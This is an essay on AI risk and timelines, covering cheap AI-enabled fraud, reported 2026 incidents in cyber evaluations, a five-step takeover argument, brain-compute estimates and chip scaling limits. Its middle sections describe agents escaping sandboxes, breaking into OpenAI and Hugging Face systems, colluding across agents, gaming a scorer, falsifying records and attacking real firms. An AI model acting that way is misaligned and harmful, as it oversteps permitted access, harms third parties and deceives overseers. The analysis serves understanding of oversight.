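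Carlini's main example is phishing. Most fraudulent emails are crude and fool hardly anyone. A convincing imitation of a message from the victim's bank or boss works much better, but a person may need hours or days to research each victim, so the fraud is profitable only against rich targets. An attack is worth trying roughly when p × v > c, where p is the chance that the victim pays, v is the amount and c is the cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs $300 and one victim in a hundred pays, each success has to bring in more than $30,000. If a model does the work for $3, the threshold falls to $300, and almost everybody is worth attacking. Carlini adds that models had become a hundred times cheaper in three years.

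Carlini applies the same reasoning to surveillance. Governments and companies already hold enormous amounts of data about people, most of whom are protected because nobody has time to read it. A human watcher may also object to the work or tell a journalist. Other harms come from models that are not good enough for the jobs they do. Companies already use them to screen tenants and job applicants, who cannot find out why they were rejected. Carlini doubts that one such failure will cost billions, but finds it plausible that a billion dollars of harm could be spread over a few hundred million people, few of whom would have reason to complain about losing a few dollars.

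Some of the dangers he worries about require more capable models. In 2025 he thought large-scale phishing required little improvement, mass surveillance a bit more, and mass unemployment quite a lot. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would pass 10% within five years if nobody intervened. He also fears that rulers who can replace officials and police with machines will need the support of far fewer people. He thinks human extinction would require still more improvement, is less likely than the other harms, and would certainly come after them.

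The cost argument is strong because it depends on prices, not on any theory of intelligence. Carlini's claim that models never refuse is weaker, since developers train them to refuse harmful requests. He replies that people can trick models into complying, and that a model usually cannot distinguish someone who wants to fix a security flaw from someone who wants to exploit it. An attacker also needs only one model that complies. Still, the list mixes problems that programmers can work on directly, such as fraud and unreliable screening, with unemployment and political power, which depend far more on governments.

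### The break-ins of 2026

When Carlini wrote about computer attacks, he had human attackers in mind. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Its agents got out of the isolated computers they were supposed to stay on, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI, no person directed any of this and it did not affect its customers' data.

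OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents broke in to get a passing score, a more elaborate version of what the boat did by circling. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the exercises. They expected the automatic scorer to check their method too, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on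 Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the break-in gained the agents nothing.

The counts by Wijk and colleagues are approximate because they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI's account also shows that much depended on people's decisions. The company ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products. When it later gave a model the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

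Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic discovered this when it checked its records after OpenAI's disclosure. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests. The worst case exposed several hundred rows of a company's working database. In another, harmful code that a model had published ran on 15 real computers.

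Anthropic considers this more an operational failure than a fault in its models' aims, and saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. But Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Only the newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. This may be progress, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases.

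The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual protections against misuse. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to try to get harmful code into an open-source project. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm and is uncertain how far the model recognised it was acting on real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that another tester reported further cases the same day.

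The institute's rate of 8% cannot be compared with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a huge variety of runs, while the institute counted attempts on a small number of difficult challenges. In all these tests people had asked the models to hack something, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model doing someone's accounts would attack a stranger. They do show that models well short of general intelligence can break into real organisations when their goals and surroundings are badly set up. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", a fitting name because the genie in the stories grants a wish as worded and the wisher regrets it.

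### From a bad goal to a catastrophe

The agents in July 2026 were only trying to get a passing score, and nobody lost control of the world. The argument that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe starts from a much stronger machine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

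1. A company builds such a system and gives it real work to do.
2. Training has left the system with an aim or habit that its makers did not intend, and their tests do not reveal it.
3. The system pursues that aim consistently over a long time.
4. It gathers money, access and influence and avoids correction, because these help with almost any aim.
5. People fail to stop it before it does irreversible harm.

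Two older ideas support this chain. The orthogonality thesis holds that great intelligence can be combined with almost any aim, so a very capable system would not automatically have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is the reason given in step 4. Chin observes that people who argue this way seldom spell out the physical steps to disaster. A system without a body would need to act through robots, computer networks or people who follow its instructions. Amodei does not consider this much of an obstacle, because plenty of people already work for someone they have never met.

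Amodei rejects the strongest version of the argument, that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. In his experience, clean theories about how models will behave often turn out wrong. Models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and later training seems to select among these more than it installs a single goal. He accepts a looser version, that models already develop odd behaviour for many reasons and that some of it will be both persistent and destructive. A model might decide, for instance, that it is in a video game and wins by eliminating the other players. In one real case, Mythos 5 had harmful code running on strangers' computers because it mistook the real internet for a simulation.

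The July break-in gives some support to step 4, because some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began to collect access and passwords that might help the group. It supports step 3 much less, because the agents were disorganised and got in each other's way. Several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical, and left, which also counts against Carlini's claim that a model will never refuse. OpenAI began shutting down the runs when it noticed what was happening.

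The 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents got into real systems, and in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the record on a small scale. So some of these abilities exist in a weak form, but defeating a society would take far more.

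Estimates of the danger vary too much to be of much use. Axios gives Amodei's as 10–25% and that of the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy as 99.99%, while Yann LeCun thinks a catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton says 10–20%, but calls any such number a wild guess. Some of this spread is to be expected, because the danger depends on a chain of uncertain steps. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 3%. At 80% per step, it is 33%. Premise 2 is only that such systems can do grave harm, and the lower figure is enough to support it.

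People could also lose control gradually, without an AI takeover. Chin describes people handing over more and more work to AI systems until they can no longer support themselves or run things without those systems. He compares this to the unplanned crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sale set off trading programs, none of them intelligent. US share indices fell, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion, then recovered, all within half an hour.

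Terrorists may not need a fully general system either. The person who posted anthrax to American politicians and others in 2001 killed five people, and investigators concluded that he had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment. Carlini argues that the public is safer because a large attack usually needs several kinds of expertise, and a group of would-be murderers is much harder to find than a single one. A model that supplied the missing expertise would remove part of this protection. When Chin wrote in 2025, researchers disagreed about whether language models significantly helped would-be attackers.

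### Whether milder machines give warning

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (June 2023), Schneier explained why he did not expect AI to cause human extinction, although he had just signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He said he had meant that AI deserved similar attention to those dangers but was "not something to panic over". He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicts that people will build annoying machines, then grumpy ones, then more intelligent and belligerent ones, long before anyone builds a truly malevolent one. Schneier concluded that people would see any new security risks coming long before they arrived.

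Schneier has good reason to expect this, because the dangers of new technologies usually come from older ones. In 2018 he pointed out that most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with human drivers. He objects to alarm about machines that nobody has yet built, but he doesn't argue for doing nothing. He agreed with other researchers that the more urgent harms of existing systems deserve more weight.

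Brooks's order of events has held up well so far. The agents of July 2026 were belligerent in a narrow way, and they appeared before anything able to defeat a society. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but its record of noticing warnings and acting on them is mixed. The first message between agents appeared on 12 May. By late May one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. They closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier activity as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

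The earliest break-in at Anthropic happened in April, but neither the company nor the two victims it had managed to contact had noticed anything before its review. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin that review on 23 July. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and found all three incidents the next day. The AI Security Institute's agents still acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, although the institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and paused some training.

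These incidents are the kind of warning Schneier expected, but they also show that a warning can be in a company's own records for months without protecting anybody. People looked only after a break-in at another company. That delay was tolerable in 2026 because the damage was limited and OpenAI could still shut its agents down. It would be bad to find out this late about a system that could do irreversible harm the first time. Agents that falsify records could also make later signs harder to find, and anyone who prefers to wait is relying on people to recognise those signs in time.

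Carlini hopes people will learn from smaller harms, but he admits this hope has the same weakness. It depends on a slow takeoff, meaning a long interval between the first generally capable systems and those that could threaten everyone. If that interval lasted only days or weeks, which he thinks is unlikely, a warning would come too late. He is less dismissive of a slower failure, in which the smaller harms arrive as predicted and governments are still arguing about them when the larger ones begin.

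### Dangers that do not depend on the date

People already use cheap models for fraud, rely on systems that screen tenants or applicants badly, and run agents that damage real computers in pursuit of a score. A programmer who expects general intelligence in 2100, or never, has the same reason to reduce these dangers as one who expects it next year. The earlier calculation about lead times does not apply to them, because there is no future deadline to meet. If protection takes five years to build, each year of delay in starting adds a year of preventable harm.

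Mass surveillance, large-scale unemployment and help with biological weapons are harder to classify. They may need better models than today's, but those models could arrive well before general intelligence. Someone deciding when to act on biological weapons should therefore look at how much models help with biology rather than rely on forecasts of general intelligence.

Timelines matter most for loss of control on a scale that threatens a whole society. That danger depends on when systems become good enough at planning, concealment and resisting shutdown, which might happen while they are still poor judges of philosophical arguments or research ideas. If the hardware and neuroscience objections are sound, people have more time to prepare for that danger, but not more time to deal with the agents that companies are already running.

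## Whether computers match the brain in computing power

Hardware limits give people extra time only if computers lack the power that general intelligence needs. Nobody can measure how much power that is directly, because nobody has built a machine with general intelligence. So people who raise the hardware objection usually compare computers with the human brain, the one thing that certainly has general intelligence, and argue that the brain computes far more.

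Brains and computers can be compared in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs), such as additions or multiplications, done each second. A brain does not literally add decimals, so its "FLOP/s" means the number a computer would need to do the brain's work. Serious estimates run from about 10^13 to 10^21, a factor of 100 million. They differ mainly because some people think the computer has to reproduce what goes on inside the brain's cells, while others think it only has to get the same results.

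### How Dettmers reached 10^21

A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses on each and by the spikes per second. According to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), Kurzweil's 1999 estimate assumed 100 trillion connections doing 200 calculations a second each, or 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in total. Kurzweil expected computers to reach the brain's power by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow by about 2030.

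Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, rejected this count in a 2015 essay, partly because Kurzweil relied on the neuroscience of 2005. Dettmers claimed that knowledge in the field doubles about every year, so scientists in 2005 had less than 1% of the knowledge they had in 2015. This argument is weak because even many new findings can leave an old estimate roughly unchanged.

His better argument is about what happens before a neuron fires. Signals arrive on branching dendrites. Kurzweil's count treats dendrites as passive cables that carry every signal to the cell body to be added up. But when enough charge builds up in one branch, the branch can produce a spike of its own. This dendritic spike opens channels in neighbouring branches and amplifies the signals there, and it may or may not make the whole neuron fire. Researchers had known about dendritic spikes for years, but Dettmers says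 it took until 2013 to get the data showing that the spikes matter for processing information.

Dettmers thought this made a neuron resemble a small convolutional network, the kind of deep network that programmers use for images. Such a network passes a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and does the same multiplications at every position. It then often keeps only the largest of several neighbouring results, a step called max-pooling. In his comparison, the dendritic tree acts as a filter followed by something close to max-pooling, and the cell body applies a second filter over time. Neurons also sometimes fail to fire even when they have enough charge, which he compared to dropout, where parts of a network are randomly switched off during training.

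To count operations he needed the size of the filters. People take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, or 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, so he gave each filter five time steps. The other dimensions are the number of dendrites and the number of branches on each. With average values for the whole brain, the calculation is:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 steps) × (5 branches × 50 dendrites × 5 steps) = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

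Multiplying only the neurons, the synapses and the rate, as Kurzweil did, would give 1.7 × 10^17. The remaining factor of 6,250 comes from treating each neuron as a convolutional network. Dettmers acknowledged that methods needing less computation can reproduce real neurons' signals, but he chose convolution because a network built from it can learn. He called the total a lower bound because it leaves out learning, genes, proteins and the brain's other cells.

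He then compared the total with Tianhe-2, at the time the fastest supercomputer on the standard ranking. He credited it with 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s, its score on a benchmark that tests both data movement and calculation speed. His figure for the brain was almost two million times higher, a gap of 21 doublings. At 1.8 years per doubling, computers would match the brain in 2053, and at three years per doubling in 2078. He also gave 2037 as the date under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate, though that date requires a doubling about every year. He favoured 2078 because the network links between computers, which deep learning relies on heavily, were improving slowly. Since he also thought his figure for the brain was too low, he considered a date after 2100 plausible. He therefore concluded that a singularity, meaning runaway progress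 once machines surpass people, was unlikely this century.

### What Byrnes found wrong with the sum

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, replied in 2021. He agreed that simulating a brain takes a lot of computing power by ordinary standards, but thought the multiplication could not be right. It assumes a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a dendritic branch on the same neuron, even though most synapses are not on that branch, or even on the same dendrite. A program could process the synapses on each branch, pass a summary towards the cell body, and combine the summaries there. The work would then grow with the number of synapses plus the number of branches. For the formula's average neuron, that means 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million, or about 240 times fewer.

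Byrnes also objected to the time steps. The formula pairs each of the last five moments at the synapse with each of the last five moments at the branch, so it counts everything 25 times. A program would normally store the neuron's current state and update it, which takes about one calculation per step. Most synapses are also silent at any given moment, and skipping those reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Altogether, he thought the figure was about 50,000 times too high.

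Purkinje cells, the largest neurons, show how much the estimate depends on the pairing. They are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and make up only about one neuron in 860. The essay gives each of them some 100,000 synapses and a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5. The formula then gives 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for Purkinje cells alone, about half the total for the whole brain. If the program instead does one operation for each synapse and one for each branch, without repeating the time steps, the figure for Purkinje cells is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

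Byrnes asked readers not to divide 10^21 by 50,000 and treat the result as his estimate. He had shown only that one calculation was wrong, and he deferred to Carlsmith for an actual estimate. In December 2025 he added a note withdrawing many details from the opening part of his reply, but said he was more confident than ever in his criticism of the calculation.

That criticism still assumes a computer has to imitate neurons. A pocket calculator needs one operation to add two numbers, but a program that imitated the calculator by tracking the voltage in every transistor would need thousands. Simulating a mechanism can take far more computation than running the algorithm it carries out. Byrnes responded similarly to the list of genes and proteins that the essay left out, although he described his response as intuition rather than a rigorous argument. If he is right, those details make the brain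 harder to simulate without making its abilities harder to match.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith investigated the question for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He did not try to find the smallest possible number. His main estimate multiplies three quantities:

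- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average.
- Each spike that arrives takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to model.

The product is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but their average rate is much lower because spikes use a lot of energy. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The 200 per second in the older counts is therefore more than 100 times too high as an average.

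The number of operations per spike is more of a guess. A spike raises or lowers the charge in the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse, and a computer can model that with one addition. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations to cover a published estimate of 40 and leave room for things he had missed. Deciding when each neuron fires takes further work. A simple model needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and a classic, more detailed model needs about a million. For 100 billion neurons, the totals are roughly 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s, both within his range.

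Dendrites remained Carlsmith's largest source of uncertainty about firing. He cites an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation, that they add little computation. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated function, which takes 10 FLOPs, uses 1,010 FLOPs in total. Suppose the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which adds up its own 100 inputs and applies its own function, and the neuron then combines the ten results in the same way. The total rises only to 1,120, because a tree cannot connect every input to every branch. Byrnes made the same objection to pairing synapses with branches. Dendrites add more if the program has to recalculate every branch a thousand times a second whether or not a spike has arrived, and Carlsmith admits that this could raise his figure a hundredfold or more.

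Some newer evidence also supports Dettmers. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, even higher than the figure in the 2015 essay. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, a far smaller network with a single middle layer was enough, so the complexity seemed to come from a real feature of the neuron. Carlsmith took the result seriously but did not adopt the number. Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might work, and they were trying to predict every spike very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require.

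Physics sets a rough ceiling on the brain's computing power. Under Landauer's principle, any device must spend a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which allows it at most 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second, according to an estimate quoted by Carlsmith. At the 2015 essay's figure of 10^21 FLOP/s, that would be only about 20 operations per FLOP, and a single FLOP consists of many simpler steps. A brain that fast would therefore have to run very close to the physical limit, or beyond it.

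Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 below 10%. He warned that he was not a neuroscientist and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. The science is also immature. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons in a small worm since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. This uncertainty justifies the wide range and makes it rash to treat 10^15 as a measurement. But the lower figures are better supported, because the case for 10^21 rests largely on an implausible multiplication.

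### One chip, one cluster and one brain

Suppose a chip in a data centre does 10^15 FLOP/s and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. These round numbers are roughly right for Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and newer chips are faster. A cluster of 200,000 such chips does 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and uses 300 megawatts. For each estimate of the brain's computing power, the table shows what it would take to match one brain, and to do so for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years of human learning.

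| Estimate | FLOP/s | Chips needed | Power | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 1/100 | 15 watts | 10^22 | 50 seconds |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^15 | 1 | 1.5 kilowatts | 10^24 | 83 minutes |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 100 | 150 kilowatts | 10^26 | 6 days |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 1 million | 1.5 gigawatts | 10^30 | 160 years |

The cluster has the computing power of 200,000 brains on the middle estimate, 2,000 on the high estimate, and a fifth of one on Dettmers's estimate. Single machines already covered the range in 2020, when a $10,000 chip did about 10^14 FLOP/s and Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, did 4 × 10^17.

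These are peak speeds, which real programs do not reach because chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Carlsmith deliberately left that problem out of his estimate. If the chips do useful work 40% of the time, every chip count in the table rises by a factor of 2.5. That change is very small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

The brain is much more energy-efficient on most of these estimates. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip uses 75 times as much power as a brain. But at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 15 cents an hour, which is cheap for anything that could do a person's job. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the electricity would cost $150,000 an hour, which hardly any job would justify.

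Current models give a rough check on the highest figure. If the models that now write software and work out the rules of unfamiliar games needed 10^21 FLOP/s, a company would need a million chips for every copy it ran, and could not offer them to the public at anything like present prices. Much intellectual work therefore needs far less computing than Dettmers's 2015 essay attributed to a brain. This does not settle how much computing is needed for the judgment that models still lack. Dettmers warned against drawing conclusions from narrow successes, because a program that names the objects in photographs is far from understanding a scene as people do.

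### Running a system and training it

A system also has to be trained, and training it takes much more computing than running it. Carlsmith mentions an image network that needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A human brain also runs for about a billion seconds before a person is an experienced adult, so the last two columns of the table give a rough idea of what training might take.

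The most advanced AI of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The computing used in the largest training runs has since grown about 3.6 times a year, according to figures quoted in Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). At that rate, the largest runs in 2026 would use roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, but a cluster of 200,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed could do that much computing in about a month. The extrapolated figure is twice the brain's lifetime total on Carlsmith's high estimate, 200 times the total on his middle estimate, and 1/5,000 of the total on Dettmers's estimate.

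By the same extrapolation, computing power has grown much faster than Dettmers forecast. If a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP lasts 100 days, the machines average 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is about 40,000 times the speed he gave for Tianhe-2, so some 15 of his 21 doublings have happened in eleven years. His preferred rate would have produced fewer than four. The comparison somewhat favours the newer machines, because training uses less precise arithmetic than his benchmark did and companies have spent far more on their clusters. But Carlsmith expected low precision to be good enough for modelling synapses, and an expensive machine can still match the brain's computing power.

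This also counts against the idea that matching the brain's computing power is enough. On the lowest estimate, a human lifetime of learning takes 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 was trained with ten times that much and was nowhere near general intelligence. On the middle estimate, today's largest models have been trained with the equivalent of 200 lifetimes and are still poor at some kinds of judgment. One possible explanation is that the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s. Another is that current training methods get less out of each operation than the brain does. A third is that a baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network starts with random numbers. If either of the last two explanations is right, computers lack a better way of learning, although more computing power might make up for that.

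### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons of this kind in a 2020 report to forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra's method starts with several guesses, called anchors, about how much computing it would take to train such a system. The most natural ones combine the brain's FLOP/s with an assumption about how long a stretch of activity the system has to plan over, from seconds to years. Longer stretches need more computing because the system has to run for longer before anyone can tell whether it did well. The most extreme anchor is all the computing done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave each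 anchor a weight and combined them.

She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow. This is the amount of computing a company can afford for training, multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. If training needs R FLOP, the largest current run uses A, and effective compute grows g times a year, then the wait in years is

log(R/A) / log(g)

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 as about twelve powers of ten. He says Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected growth of 3.6 times a year, which would cover that distance in 22 years, by 2042. He uses an estimate of 10.7 times a year for actual growth, which would cover it in 12 years, by 2032. This calculation is simplified, and the full models give somewhat different dates because they spread their probability over several anchors. Davidson's model gave 2043, or 2030 when John Crox put in the newer growth figures.

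Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the newer estimate is 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had also said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least.

Her figure for the brain mattered much less. At growth of 10.7 times a year, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by less than three years, so there is little reason to argue at length over whether the brain does 10^14 or 10^17 FLOP/s. That doesn't make the date reliable, because the formula works only if enough computing, combined with steadily improving methods, produces the system. The recalculated date of 2030 is not independent evidence either, since it agrees with what many forecasters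 now think and nobody yet knows whether they are right.

### Why matching the brain does not give a date

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the whole approach is mistaken. He does this through an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published a forecast of this kind in 1988. Moravec studied the retina to estimate the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow.

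Yudkowsky says the arrival date of general intelligence depends on three things. The first is how much computing power is available, which people can graph and extrapolate. The second is how much they know about building minds, which is far harder to measure. The third is how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge, and he thinks we know almost nothing about that. A forecaster who predicts the available computing power exactly can still be wrong about the date by decades.

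Yudkowsky was sure that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with less computing than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps a second in sequence. A chip can imitate many slow parallel processes by running them in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. He also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. In 2015, Dettmers had thought it naive to expect general intelligence from much less computing, because brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily. But brains are made of living cells and have to fit inside a skull, so even a highly optimised one could be far from the best possible computer.

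This argument is compatible with an early date. Yudkowsky expected general intelligence before the 2050s, partly because he thought researchers would find a new method by then. Alexander sees no such method so far and thinks Cotra was right to bet on smooth, measurable progress, but he credits Yudkowsky with seeing that AI could arrive early in several ways. Both judgments seem fair. Cotra's model was useful once people corrected its inputs, but it had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

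Yudkowsky's objection applies equally to sceptics and enthusiasts. If reaching the brain's computing power does not show when general intelligence will come, falling short of it does not show that general intelligence is far away. To show that, a sceptic would need to establish the amount of computing power below which no method could work. Carlsmith compares his own task to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would be enough to build one like it. The answer does not rule out building a bridge with fewer bricks. Similarly, even if a computer did need Dettmers's figure of 10^21 FLOP/s to imitate a brain, that would not show that every intelligent machine needs as much.

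### What is left of the shortfall

A sceptic can still hold that neurons are as complicated as the seven-layer network suggests and that no shortcut exists. Carlsmith allows for this, but puts the probability that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. Training at that level for a human lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, about 5,000 times the estimated size of today's largest runs. If those runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, companies would get there in less than seven years, even without better algorithms. So unless growth slows a great deal, the 2015 essay's conclusion about the rest of the century no longer follows from its own figure for the brain.

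More plausibly, present methods learn so inefficiently that they need many times the computing a human brain does in a lifetime. Cotra's larger anchors allow for this, and the record from GPT-3 onwards fits it. A programmer who believes this has some reason to expect a longer wait, but how much longer depends on how quickly computing power and training methods improve. On the better-supported estimates, the gap between today's chips and the brain is too small to justify decades of delay by itself.

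## Whether chips and data centres can keep growing

A programmer who accepts that today's computers roughly match the brain can still expect general intelligence to take a long time if computing power is about to stop growing. Part of the case for an early date is that larger training runs will help give models some kinds of judgment they now lack. In December 2025 Dettmers, whose 2015 estimate of the brain's computing power was so high, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that chips have almost stopped improving. He thought companies had "maybe one, maybe two more years" in which they could still improve models by making training runs larger.

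### Why Dettmers expects growth to stop

His argument has five steps.

1. Moving data around a computer costs more than calculating with it, and the difference grows as transistors shrink.
2. Steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources.
3. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most deep learning, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic on shorter numbers.
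4. Better ways of connecting chips into racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Improving chips used to cancel out the exponential cost of progress. Now that they have stopped improving, companies have to pay that cost in full, and it will soon be physically impossible to go on.

The first step is the best supported, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a language model has 50 billion weights of two bytes each, or 100 gigabytes in total. To produce the next word for one user, the chip has to fetch every weight from memory and do about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. According to the computer architect John Hennessy's slides for *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), a recent Google chip, the TPU v7, can do 2.3 × 10^15 operations a second, but its memory delivers only 7.37 × 10^12 bytes a second. Fetching the weights takes 13.6 milliseconds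 and the arithmetic takes 0.04, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

A company can reduce this waste by serving many users together, because the chip then fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. With about 310 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. On Google's TPU v2, an earlier chip in the same series, that number would have been 77. It has risen because arithmetic speed has since grown fiftyfold and memory speed only twelvefold. Memory access also uses far more energy than arithmetic. In older measurements that Hennessy reproduces, one 16-bit multiplication uses 1.1 picojoules, while one access to memory outside the chip uses 1,300 to 2,600.

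Hennessy agrees with Dettmers about more than memory. He thinks specialised chips are near the end of their first decade of rapid improvement, with "easy gains largely harvested", and that scaling up existing models alone is unlikely to produce general intelligence. But he wants new algorithms, models and chip designs, and his slide on when general intelligence might arrive reads "5-10 years?". Accepting the physics of memory clearly doesn't require accepting the conclusion in Dettmers's title.

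The second step also fits the evidence fairly well. If a model's ability S depends on its training compute C as S = a + b log C, each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024.

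Still, models without that kind of training improved by only 6 points a year, so a new method more than doubled the rate. Progress can also be linear on one measure and exponential on another. While the index rose steadily, the length of the software tasks that models could complete doubled every few months. Dettmers may be right that progress is linear in some sense, but linear progress can still have large results.

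### Whether general intelligence needs a body

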